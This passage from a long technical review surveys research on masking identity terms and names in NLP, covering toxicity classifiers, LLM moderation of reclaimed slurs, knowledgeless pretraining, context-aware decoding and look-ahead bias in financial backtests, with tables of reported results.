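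Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 extends the example to any number of features and training examples. It separates directions in which the training data vary from directions they never cover, such as z2 above. Removing the cue raises the error exactly when two conditions hold. First, the relation between the cue and the label must have the same sign in the covered and uncovered directions, with the uncovered ones weighted by how much the test data vary along them. Second, the model must give the cue less than twice the weight that would be best for the uncovered directions. In the example, the signs agree if α is positive. The best weight for z2 is 2/α, and the learned weight of 1 is less than twice that if α is below 4.

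Removal can help one group of comments and hurt another because the conditions depend on the test data. Suppose there is a third feature, the true weights are [2, 2, 2], and the cue is s = z1 + 2·z2 − 2·z3. After training on the same single example, the model with the cue has effective weights of [2, 2, −2], and the model without it has weights of [2, 0, 0]. Removal therefore hurts accuracy on comments that differ mainly in z2 and helps on those that differ mainly in z3.

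Khani and Liang prove that removing the cue can raise or lower the error even after the data are balanced, because the outcome also depends on the other features. Balancing, a common suggestion, means adding or reweighting comments until each identity term appears equally often with both labels.

### Removing one cue strengthens another

Now suppose the true weights are [2, 2, 2] and there are two cues, s1 = z1 − 3·z2 and s2 = z1 − 3·z3. The only training example again has z1 = 1 and zeros elsewhere. With both cues available, the learner spreads the required total of 2 evenly over z1, s1 and s2, so each gets a weight of 2/3. If an engineer removes s2, the weights on z1 and s1 each rise to 1.

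| Cues available | Weight on s1 | The model behaves like |
|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 | 2/3 | [2, −2, −2] |
| s1 | 1 | [2, −3, 0] |
| None | – | [2, 0, 0] |

Removing s2 brings the third weight closer to its true value of 2 and pushes the second further away. Removing both cues would be better in this example. The shift happens when the two cues are positively correlated in the training data, as "Muslim" and "mosque" are likely to be. A model trained without "Muslim" may then rely more on "mosque", much as a detail elsewhere in a résumé can replace a hidden name.

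Khani and Liang looked for this effect in photographs of celebrities, where a small neural network predicted whether the person was wearing lipstick. One model could use both hair colour and earrings as cues, and another could use only earrings. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy under the worst change to the earrings cue from 68.5% to 66.7%. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from 83.9% to 83.5%, so the gap between the two accuracies widened by only 1.4 points.

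### The experiment on toxic comments

For the toxicity experiment, Khani and Liang used about 11,000 Wikipedia comments that contain at least one of 17 identity terms. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model, on weighted word counts from 500 labelled comments. One version used the comments with the identity terms included, and the other used a special token in their place. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

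| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under the worst swap |
|---|---|---|
| Terms visible | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Terms masked | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Terms masked, with self-training | 89.6% | 89.6% |

The worst-swap score counts a comment as correct only if the model classifies it correctly whichever identity term it contains. As in other swap tests, the masked model's score can't fall, so the useful result is the other model's 15-point fall, which shows how often its answer depended on the term.

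Masking the identity terms lowered average accuracy by only 1.1 points, but it affected particular groups much more. The largest difference in true positive rate (the share of toxic comments that a model catches) between comments mentioning different groups fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points. The corresponding gap for harmless comments fell from 20.5 to 1.8 points.

Masking narrowed the gap partly because the model caught less abuse. On comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for harmless ones and fell by 40 points for toxic ones. Gay people had fewer innocent comments removed but were exposed to many more insults. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the gap doesn't measure.

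### Self-training on unlabelled comments

Self-training tries to keep the accuracy of the model that sees the terms without keeping its dependence on them. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled comments with the terms visible.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled comments.
3. Train a second model on both sets with the terms masked.

In the first worked example with α = 3, the model with the cue would predict 3 for an unlabelled example with z1 = 0 and z2 = 1. The second model has to reproduce that value without the cue, so it learns [2, 3]. Khani and Liang prove that in the linear case the second model makes the same predictions as the first on all normal data, but its predictions don't change if someone changes only the cue. It also copies the first model's mistakes. With α = 5 it would learn [2, 5], which is worse than the [2, 0] that masking alone gives.

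On the toxic comments, self-training recovered 0.6 of the 1.1 points of accuracy lost. Khani and Liang attribute the rest to the labels. Some comments are toxic about one group but not about another. Others have biased labels, such as "username is gay", which annotators marked as toxic. A model that uses the word "gay" is scored as correct when it reproduces that label, so some of the lost accuracy isn't worth recovering.

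### From small classifiers to pretrained models

The toxicity experiment suits the theory well because the classifier is linear and the 500 training comments leave many words uncovered. Larger training sets leave fewer gaps. In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, Khani and Liang found that the difference between models with and without the cue shrank as they added training data.

Pretraining weakens the argument further. The linear model gives no weight to a word that never occurs in the labelled data, whereas BERT's pretraining texts contained most insults, so it already represents them near similar words. Chiang (2021) makes a more specific argument in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*. BERT is pretrained to guess hidden words from their context. If the context fully determines whether a comment is toxic, the model's guess at the hidden word is at least as informative about the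 label as the word itself, and at least as easy to learn from. Fine-tuning can then use the context from the start. In an artificial task where the cue was right 96% of the time, such pretraining cut the average number of steps a two-layer network needed to reach a perfect solution from 1,953 to 857.

The assumption fails for comments like the one about the kitchen, where the context doesn't determine the label. More pretraining also doesn't necessarily weaken the link a model makes between identity and toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava split CivilComments into toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities, and measured accuracy on the worst of these 16 groups. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT and resists word-overlap shortcuts better, scored 55.7% against BERT's 59.0%.

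The third reason should therefore matter most for small models with few labels, and less for pretrained models with plenty of data. It doesn't apply directly to a large language model that follows a written moderation policy, because that model hasn't been fitted to labelled comments. The first two reasons apply to all these models.

### Penalising reliance on identity terms

Kennedy and colleagues leave the terms in the text and add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty uses an explanation method, a procedure that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. To find the importance φ(w) of a word w, the method replaces the words around it with alternatives from a language model, several times over. For each version, it computes how far the "hateful" score drops when w is blanked out, and φ(w) is the average drop. The training loss is

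L = classification error + α · Σ φ(w)²,

where the sum runs over the identity terms in the post and α now stands for the strength of the penalty. Suppose that blanking out "black" lowers the score by 2 points on average. With α = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.4 to the loss.

Because the penalty averages the drop over different surroundings, it discourages a model from reacting to "black" regardless of the words around it, but not from reacting to "black" in combination with particular neighbours. A simpler version measures the drop in the original post only, so it discourages useful combinations as well.

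Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and separately on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. To test for false positives, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the 25 terms and assumed that none was hate speech. The comparison method deletes the terms in both training and testing. The table shows results for the models trained on Gab, averaged over ten runs.

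| BERT trained on Gab | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.9 | 66.8 | 77.8% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 89.8% |
| Penalty without averaging, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 89.4% |
| Penalty with averaging, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 83.2% |
| Penalty with averaging, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.1% |

The strong penalty and deletion did about equally well on the news articles. On Gab, however, deletion lowered F1 by 4.5 points and the strong penalty by only 1.2. The difference was in recall, because deletion made the model miss more hate speech. The weaker penalty had the best F1 but removed less than half of the excess false positives. Results varied between runs, with standard deviations of 2.6 to 5.0 points on the news articles, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Training with the penalty also took about four times as long.

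The advantage was less clear when models were tested on a different platform from the one they were trained on. For models trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, deletion lowered F1 from 42.8 to 39.1, and the averaged penalty lowered it to between 39.2 and 41.9. For models trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, deletion raised F1 from 53.8 to 55.3, and the averaged penalty raised it to between 55.8 and 56.8.

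The ranking of words by importance also changed. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places, while "poisoned" and "infection" rose into the top 20. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the model had learned from the context of the identity terms. But "stayed" rose by 5,606 places, and "alive" and "ought" also entered the top 20. None of these three words is obviously connected with hate speech, and they may be new shortcuts of the kind that Khani and Liang's theory predicts.

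A model that never flags anything would also do well on a test of only harmless articles, so the result has to be read together with recall. *HateCheck* (2020) tests for both kinds of error in one challenge set, which includes neutral statements about protected groups and disguised hateful ones, such as hate phrased as an opinion.

### Masking identity terms across four platforms

Ramponi and Tonelli tested whether changing the data can do as well. They trained BERT on posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab or Stormfront and tested it on all four. They either deleted the identity terms from the training data or replaced them all with a single reserved token, but left the test posts unchanged. The classifier can therefore use what BERT learned about "Muslim" in pretraining, but it was never trained on labeled posts containing the word.

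The table gives averages over all pairs of platforms. F1 is averaged over the two labels, and the false positive rate covers only posts with identity terms.

| Training data | Same platform: F1 | Same platform: false positives | Other platforms: F1 | Other platforms: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.6 | 17.4% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Identity terms deleted | 72.0 | 13.3% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
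| Identity terms masked | 72.3 | 9.1% | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Other suspicious words masked | 72.8 | 16.5% | 63.9 | 23.2% |
| Only the most ambiguous third kept | 71.5 | 18.5% | 62.9 | 26.0% |

Masking halved the false positives on other platforms and lowered F1 by two points. The false positive rate fell for all 12 combinations of different platforms, and F1 fell for 11 of them. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that masking beats deletion because the model learns to associate the reserved token with hate speech, and that token never appears in a test post. After a deletion, the model would instead associate hate speech with the neighbouring words, which do appear in test posts. This is the same shift from one cue to another, and a placeholder may limit it.

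The last row shows the risk of leaving the choice to an automatic filter. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) found that the most ambiguous training posts had the weakest links between identity terms and toxicity, but training on those posts alone produced more false positives than training on the original data.

The two studies don't settle whether the penalty or masking is better. Ramponi and Tonelli did not test the penalty, and Kennedy and colleagues compared it only with deletion, although masking has since performed better than deletion. The studies' figures aren't comparable either, because although both use Gab and Stormfront, they define the test sets and the F1 score differently. Ramponi and Tonelli don't report how many hateful posts with identity terms the masked model missed, but its lower F1 suggests that it missed more, as Khani and Liang's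 masked classifier did.

### Trade-offs in newer methods

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested several explanation penalties on comments about race, gender and religion. The penalties consistently narrowed the differences between groups in the share of toxic comments missed, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Earlier work had found such penalties less useful, which Wang and colleagues attribute to choosing the penalty's strength by accuracy alone. They used both accuracy and fairness to choose it, but selected a separate model for each measure of fairness, so no single model necessarily had all the improvements.

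Their results for older remedies depend heavily on the measure. Training BERT on copies of comments with the group swapped reduced the average effect of a race swap on the model's probability from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but the gap between the miss rates for toxic comments about black people and about white people grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points. A swap test can't detect this gap. A model can give a comment the same score whichever group it names and still do worse for one group, because real comments about the two groups also differ in other words.

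Ravuru and Srivastava compared model-level methods by their accuracy on the worst of 16 groups. Plain BERT scored 59.0%, editing the activations 65.4%, a product of experts 66.0%, and retraining the last layer on balanced groups 71.8%. Retraining lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. They also compared two products of experts, one with a bias-only model built mainly on identity patterns and the other with one built on insults. For all eight identities, the first was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. Reducing the influence of identity terms inside the model thus had the same effect as masking them in the text, with fewer errors on harmless comments but more on toxic ones.

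*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the words annotators marked as their reasons for calling a post offensive, and penalises BERT for paying attention to other words, instead of listing words to ignore. The score on a measure that falls when a model misses attacks on identity groups rose from 0.757 to 0.835. The score for false positives barely changed, from 0.709 to 0.718, but the score for telling toxic from harmless posts that mention the same groups fell from 0.762 to 0.714.

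In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) keep the identity terms and change the text around them. Real data pair certain insults with certain groups, such as comparisons to terrorists with Muslims, so a model may fail to recognise the same comparison when it targets someone else. Calabrese and colleagues used language models to write about 364,000 posts in which every target occurs equally often with every type of hostile expression and with every label. Many of the posts are deliberately implausible, because using only plausible ones would bring the stereotypes back.

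The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, to detect threats. When trained on real posts, it scored an F1 of 73.8 on real posts and 56.6 on balanced ones. When trained on a similar number of balanced posts, it scored 73.0 on real posts and 76.1 on balanced ones. Training on balanced posts therefore removed the link between group and insult and lowered F1 on real posts by only 0.8 points. This is consistent with Khani and Liang's result about balancing, which concerns data that balance only the cue and the label. Here the other features are balanced too, which was possible because the researchers wrote the posts themselves.

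### Large language models as moderators

Platforms are now replacing trained classifiers with large language models given a moderation policy in their instructions. Engineers can mask identity terms for these models too. *COFT* (2026) masks them while a model generates text, and compares the model's predictions with and without the terms.

Instructing the model to be fair is an easier alternative. When Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, their measure of differences in false positives between religions fell from 21.1 to 4.7, and accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.5%. However, differences in accuracy between religions grew slightly.

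Removing particular words can't solve the whole problem. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined harmless comments that GPT-4o had flagged as toxic. About half contained no slur, insult or swear word. Harmless comments without such words are far more common than those with them, so GPT-4o flagged a smaller share of them, but a word list would miss every one it did flag. When the researchers asked models to imagine who had written a comment and why, the scenarios for wrongly flagged comments tended to involve politics, conspiracy theories and arguments. Adding a topic in front of a comment changed how often models flagged it, so the models' associations with topics affect the decision itself.

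Masking a reclaimed slur removes the word that a moderator has to interpret. Members of a group may use a slur among themselves to show pride or friendship, while outsiders use it as an attack. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by members of the communities concerned. No system agreed reliably with the communities' judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed by black speakers. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general ones such as GPT-4o. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

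## Large language models: names replaced at use or from pretraining on

GPT-4o and similar models learned from ordinary text, which includes the names of people and places. Few users retrain them, so a lower score on a masked prompt may come from the mismatch with the training text as well as from lost information.

In large language models, the shortcut is often to answer with a remembered fact about a name instead of using the document in the prompt.

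Two studies from 2026 mask names at different stages. Deußer and colleagues mask names only in the prompt. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, mask them in the text used for pretraining, fine-tuning and testing.

### Numbered names in reading comprehension

Masking both training and test text goes back to Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*. To test whether a neural network could answer questions by reading an article, they collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the *Daily Mail*, each with summary bullet points. They made about a million questions, each by removing one entity from a bullet point.

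Some of these questions need no reading. One *Daily Mail* headline is about a bra that helps to beat breast X, and a simple model trained on the newspaper would fill in "cancer" whatever the article said. Hermann and colleagues therefore masked the data in three steps:

1. A coreference program finds all the expressions in an article that refer to the same entity.
2. Each entity gets a marker. Jeremy Clarkson, for example, becomes "ent212" wherever the article mentions him.
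3. The markers change places at random every time the network receives the article.

The third step keeps "ent212" from becoming a new name for Clarkson.

Masking left other shortcuts in place. Articles average about 26 entities, but the one mentioned most often is the right answer to 30.5% of the CNN questions. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) checked 100 questions by hand in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*. Coreference errors made eight unanswerable. Another 17 were ambiguous or too hard for a human reader, in some cases because of the masking. Only two required information from several sentences, so a network could do well on this test without understanding much of the article.

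### Masking only the prompt

Deußer and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-27B, Qwen2.5-72B and Teuken-7B, a small model from the European project OpenGPT-X. All five date from 2024 and are well behind current models. Each model answered 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, once with the original names and once with numbered placeholders such as "LOC-1". Before scoring, a program put the original names back into the answers, so an answer of "LOC-1" could be scored as "London". The table gives scores out of 100 on five of the benchmarks, before and after masking.

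| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Teuken-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answers from retrieved documents) | 80 → 32 | 53 → 31 | 69 → 34 | 63 → 39 | 82 → 38 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 63 → 55 | 21 → 18 | 47 → 42 | 55 → 49 | 71 → 61 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 88 → 83 | 37 → 34 | 91 → 88 | 94 → 87 | 87 → 83 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 70 → 70 | 52 → 54 | 63 → 62 | 62 → 59 | 75 → 73 |
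| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 61 → 60 | 45 → 51 | 70 → 78 | 67 → 68 | 69 → 74 |

The losses are by far the largest on RGB, a benchmark that Chen, Lin and colleagues built from recent news (*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2023). The model receives a question and documents from a web search, some of them irrelevant. In most of the benchmark, an answer counts as correct only if it contains the exact text of the reference answer.

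The masked scores could be lower for reasons other than poorer reading. If the document gives only a surname and the reference answer is the full name, an answer can fail the exact match even after the program has restored the name. In one part of RGB, the model must notice factual errors that the researchers planted in the documents, which is impossible if the names that make a statement false are hidden. The English half of RGB has 500 questions, including 100 of this kind, and Deußer and colleagues also used 500. News that was recent in 2023 may also have been in the training data of models released in 2024, so some answers on the unmasked text may have come from memory.

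The models' RGB scores range from 53 to 82 with names, but only from 31 to 39 with placeholders. The narrower range suggests that the masked text or the scoring limits the scores, rather than how well each model reads.

Across all eleven benchmarks, Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of names and the loss from masking. A MuSR prompt mentions names 67 times on average, not far below RGB's 79, but masking hardly affected results on MuSR. Its stories supply what the reader needs to know about the characters, so the names only have to tell them apart.

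TruthfulQA is the only benchmark where masking helped most of the models. Four gained between 1 and 8 points, and GPT-4o mini lost 1. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names trigger false associations. If so, masking removes a real shortcut. But each model answered only 500 TruthfulQA questions, so the smallest changes could be due to chance.

Masking also caused errors unrelated to shortcuts. In a question where the euro rises from $1.36 to $1.40, the program replaced both amounts with placeholders, and GPT-4o mini concluded that the euro had fallen. In a medical question, the program changed "his wife" to "Azalea Kahler" and replaced three of the four answer options with product placeholders. The model leaned towards option A and received a full point, although the reference answer was C. Small differences in the table therefore call for some caution.

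Qwen2.5-72B lost an average of 6.9 points across all the benchmarks, while Teuken-7B lost only 2.3. Deußer and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on names. Swap tests by Elbouanani and colleagues support this conclusion, since changing a name shifted larger models' predictions more (0.105 against 0.076 on their scale). But Teuken's scores had less room to fall, because it scored zero on one benchmark and one point on another even with the names. RGB alone also accounts for 4.0 of Qwen's 6.9 points.

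### What to put in place of a name

Deußer and colleagues compared several ways of replacing names, using GPT-4o mini. On MuSR, the model scored 73 with the original names (70 in the main experiment), 70 with numbered placeholders, 58 with placeholders that gave only the entity type, and 52 with a generic mark. Hiding part of a name, as in "Lo****", worked about as well as numbered placeholders on MuSR but much worse on RGB.

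Numbered placeholders keep the characters distinct, but part of their advantage comes from scoring. A program can turn "LOC-1" back into "London", but it can't restore a name from a placeholder used for every name.

Deußer and colleagues added a short or a long note to the prompt, explaining that it was anonymised and that some context might be missing, but neither note made a consistent difference. In the relation extraction experiment with GPT-3.5, by contrast, defining each placeholder nearly doubled the score because the definitions restored some of the missing information.

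Realistic substitute names avoid the unfamiliar tokens that placeholders introduce. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that substitutes kept 94.85% of the meaning and placeholders 81.59%, as measured by BERTScore, an automatic score of text similarity. BERTScore probably favors substitutes, because a text that replaces "Varga" with "Moreno" looks more like the original than one that uses a placeholder. It also doesn't measure whether the model's answers are right.

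Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *The Text Beside the Image* by replacing exactly the same words with either substitutes or typed placeholders. They ran ordinary language tools on German cardiology letters before and after the replacement. A named-entity recogniser's agreement with its output on the original letters was 0.611 with substitutes and 0.004 with placeholders. The placeholder result is purely a case of mismatch, because the recogniser never treats "[PERSON]" as a name, however clear the sentence is. Placeholders did better when the task was to classify sections of the letters, lowering the score of 0.749 by 0.038, compared with 0.072 for substitutes.

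The number of words the masking program replaces can matter more than what it replaces them with. On court judgments with substitute names, the recogniser's agreement was 0.478 when the program replaced every word marked by any of 15 detectors, and 0.898 when it replaced only words marked by at least eight. However, the eight-detector rule also leaves more real names in the text.

Substitute names were better than placeholders at preventing the model from answering from memory. Maier and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a masked court judgment and ten candidate names for one person in it. The model chose correctly 34.0% of the time with placeholders and 11.0% with substitutes, against 10% for guessing. Maier and colleagues suggest that a placeholder leaves the model free to recall the person from the rest of the text, while a false name misleads it. Placeholders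 may therefore be too weak to prevent this recall in well-known documents.

Placeholders can even improve a system that uses retrieved documents. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's technical support assistant, which draws on old tickets. With the original tickets, the model sometimes copied a previous user's details into its answer. After a program masked identifiers in 81% of the tickets, the model wrote templates for the new user to fill in, and the answers improved. The old names were only a distraction here, whereas on RGB the hidden name is often the answer itself.

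### Models that never saw the names

Cohen and colleagues avoid the mismatch by training what they call knowledgeless models. The procedure has five steps:

1. A recogniser marks the names in the pretraining text. Dates, amounts and other numbers stay.
2. A program replaces each name with a numbered placeholder, such as "PERSON74". There is no coreference step, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually get different placeholders.
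3. The model learns to predict the next token of this text, starting from random weights.
4. Fine-tuning for each benchmark uses masked training data.
5. In use, a program masks the question and any document, runs the model, and restores the names in its answer.

Cohen and colleagues checked 50 documents by hand and estimate that the recogniser finds about 87% of names. The names it misses stay in the text, but the researchers expect these to be mostly rare ones that the model could learn little about.

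Each knowledgeless model is paired with a standard model trained on the original text, with the same architecture, amount of training data and optimisation settings. The models have between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. The table compares the pair with 1.7 billion parameters after training on 20 billion tokens. LAMA, SQuAD and Natural Questions test factual knowledge, and HaluBench tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains claims that its source doesn't support.

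| Test | Standard model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no context | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD, no context | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, with context | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD, with context | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions, with context | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| FEVER, with evidence | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| HaluBench, with source | 70.4 | 80.3 |

Without context, the knowledgeless model could answer almost no questions. Part of this failure is inevitable, because no model can recall where a placeholder like PERSON74 was born. Probing gives better evidence that the model itself lacks the knowledge. Linear classifiers identified the entity 78.4% of the time from a standard model's activations and 52.1% from a knowledgeless model's.

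When given context, the knowledgeless model did better than the standard model on every test. One claim in FEVER is that Taylor Swift wrote a song about artificial intelligence, and the evidence neither supports nor refutes it. The standard model labeled the claim "false", while the knowledgeless model correctly labeled it as not having enough information.

The gains extend to retrieved documents, where masking greatly hurt performance on RGB. Cohen and colleagues gave both models the five Wikipedia passages that a search program ranked highest for each question. After training on 10 billion tokens, the standard model scored 35.7 on Natural Questions and the knowledgeless one 44.9. The knowledgeless model also declined to answer more often, 19% of the time versus 11%. When the right passage was missing, it scored 62.7 versus 54.3 for the standard model.

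### Where the gain comes from

Separating the effect of mismatch from the effect of lost information would require testing a model trained on ordinary text and one trained on masked text, each on both kinds of text. Cohen and colleagues tested three of these four combinations. They did not test a standard model on masked text, which Deußer and colleagues did.

Without masking at test time, a knowledgeless model's FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, so training on masked text and testing on ordinary text also does harm. But the score is still higher than that of any standard model in the main results, which range from 82.7 to 87.5. At least some of the gain therefore comes from the training and remains when the names are visible.

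Cohen and colleagues also trained models on text altered in other ways, to test whether any kind of noise in the training text would have helped.

| Pretraining text | Natural Questions, with retrieval | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.7 | 77.1 |
| Random tokens masked | 36.9 | 78.0 |
| Spans of text corrupted | 37.5 | 78.6 |
| Names shuffled | 38.1 | 79.2 |
| Names masked | 44.9 | 81.4 |

Masking names clearly did best on Natural Questions. The FEVER column is less reliable. The results are supposed to come from models trained on 10 billion tokens, but the first and last FEVER scores match those reported elsewhere for models trained on 2.5 billion.

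Shuffling replaces names with random ones of the same type, so it should also stop a model from learning facts about the named entities. It produced only about a quarter of masking's gain on Natural Questions. Shuffling may give the same person several names within one document, which would make the text incoherent and could explain the smaller gain. A better comparison would give each person one random name per document, which would hide the facts and keep the text coherent without placeholders.

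Other results suggest that forgetting facts is not what makes these models better readers. When Cohen and colleagues masked only half the names in pretraining, average accuracy without context fell from 34.1% to 20.9%, but average accuracy with context rose by only 1.4 points. When they instead continued training a finished standard model on masked text, average accuracy without context fell only to 28.5%, and the average with context rose by 3.7 points, compared with 5.0 for full masking from the start. The model with continued training kept most of its knowledge and still got most of the benefit, although it also had more training overall. Practice with placeholders may matter more than ignorance of the names, especially as the test text also contains placeholders.

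The commonsense results are harder to explain. On PIQA, which tests everyday knowledge of physical objects, the knowledgeless model scored 80.7 and the standard one 75.0. Commonsense questions rarely contain names. For example, masking doesn't change "How do you show that you are agreeing with someone?", a question from a similar benchmark. The better score therefore can't come from hiding names in the question or from relying on a document. A model that doesn't have to memorise facts may have more capacity for other things, or the two models may differ in some unintended way. Either could also explain part of the gain on FEVER.

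Fine-tuning on FEVER could also teach both models the dataset's association between "did not" and refuted claims. Cohen and colleagues don't report results on the symmetric test set, where that association doesn't help.

The contrast with Deußer and colleagues fits the view that mismatch caused much of the damage on RGB, but doesn't prove it. The two studies share no benchmark. One tested models with 7 to 72 billion parameters without fine-tuning, and the other fine-tuned much smaller models for each task. Deußer and colleagues also masked amounts of money and answer options, while Cohen and colleagues kept all numbers. Fine-tuning alone is unlikely to remove the mismatch completely, since BERT still lost accuracy on FEVER after fine-tuning on masked text.

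Whether the lost knowledge matters depends on the use. An assistant that answers from a company's own documents may work better without outdated facts memorized in training. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that if the search finds nothing useful, the model has no stored knowledge to use instead. It is also unclear whether the gains would hold for commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens.

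### Moving the facts out of the model

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) leave the names in the text and change the training loss. An annotation model marks facts in the pretraining text that consist of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birthplace and Ajaccio, and adds a database lookup before each value. The loss ignores the value, so the model is trained to look up Napoleon's birthplace but not to memorise it. When the finished model writes a lookup, a program fetches the value from a database of 54.6 million facts.

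A model with 382 million parameters and access to the database wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the statements were correct, against 14.0% for a standard model of the same size. This comparison is lopsided because the standard model had no access to the database. In another test, Zhao and colleagues gave a standard model retrieved Wikipedia articles, and it did slightly worse than the database model on biographies (20.1% against 23.9%) but much better at completing single facts (75.8% against 58.7%). The main advantage of the database is that engineers can correct or delete a fact without retraining the model.

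### Subtracting what the model remembers

Neither kind of pretraining helps someone who already has a finished model. Context-aware decoding does, and it needs no training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each token it generates, once with the document and once without it. The run without the document shows what the model would answer from memory, and the method subtracts it, much as CoRE subtracts a names-only prediction:

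adjusted score(y) = (1 + α) · score(y | document, question) − α · score(y | question)

Here y is a candidate for the next token, and both scores also depend on the tokens generated so far. With α = 0, the model answers as usual. A larger α gives more weight to how the document changes the scores.

Shi and colleagues use the example of a document that lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022. An older model, asked how many times Argentina has won, answered "two", which was correct before 2022. Suppose "two" scores 5.0 and "three" 4.5 with the document, and 4.0 and 1.0 without it. With α = 1, "two" gets 2 · 5.0 − 4.0 = 6.0 and "three" gets 2 · 4.5 − 1.0 = 8.0, so the model now answers "three", in line with the document.

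The main test is NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with documents in which a random entity replaces the true answer. The model should answer with the replacement. LLaMA-30B, a model from early 2023, did so for 9.6% of the questions with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. For FLAN-T5 XXL, whose training data included the original questions, context-aware decoding raised the score only from 73.0% to 77.1% and lowered the score on the original documents from 85.5% to 82.5%.

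In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) repeated the comparison with six newer models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on two benchmarks where the document contradicts what the model learned in training and three where it doesn't.

| Decoding method | Contradictory documents | Ordinary documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
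| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on contradictory documents but lost 2.1 on ordinary ones, where it made 7.1% of the correct answers wrong. On these figures, it raises the overall average only if more than about a fifth of the documents contradict the model's memory. The losses arise because the method subtracts correct evidence when memory and document agree, as they often do. *AdaCAD* (2024) sets α separately for each token, according to how much the two runs disagree. This avoided the losses but also lost more than half of the gain.

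Factorized contrastive decoding, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, compares the full prompt with two altered versions. One replaces the instruction to use the document with an instruction to ignore it. The other keeps the instruction but substitutes an unrelated document. With ℓ for the log-probability of a token under the full prompt, and ℓ_D and ℓ_E for its log-probabilities under the altered instruction and the altered document, the adjusted score is

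ℓ + γ_D · (ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E · (ℓ − ℓ_E).

Changing the instruction has little effect when the model's memory and the document agree, so the method can give the comparison between instructions more weight (γ_D = 1.0) than the other comparison (γ_E = 0.5). On ordinary documents, the method made 3.7% of the correct answers wrong, about half as many as context-aware decoding did.

These methods make generation slower. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports that context-aware decoding takes twice as much computation as ordinary decoding because it runs the model a second time, and Lee and colleagues' method needs a third run. The methods also depend on the document being right. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out that a retrieved document may be wrong or irrelevant, in which case the model's memory could be the better source.

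Neither Shi and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tried masking the names in the prompt. Numbered placeholders would make the original and altered documents in NQ-Swap nearly identical, so a model would probably score about the same on both, but how high it would score is unknown.

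## Financial forecasting: hiding company names from a model that may know the outcome

Researchers usually judge a forecasting model with a backtest, in which they give it old documents, ask for forecasts, and compare these with what happened next. With a language model, look-ahead bias can make the result misleading. A model trained in 2024, for example, may predict from a 2018 news story that a company's shares will rise because its training data included the later rise. The company's name is a shortcut to the outcome in the backtest, but not in real use, where the outcome hasn't happened yet.

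One remedy is to mask the company's identity in the document, which financial researchers call anonymisation. The model-level remedy is to use a model that was not trained on the outcome, or to suppress what an existing model has memorised.

### Remembered outcomes and general impressions

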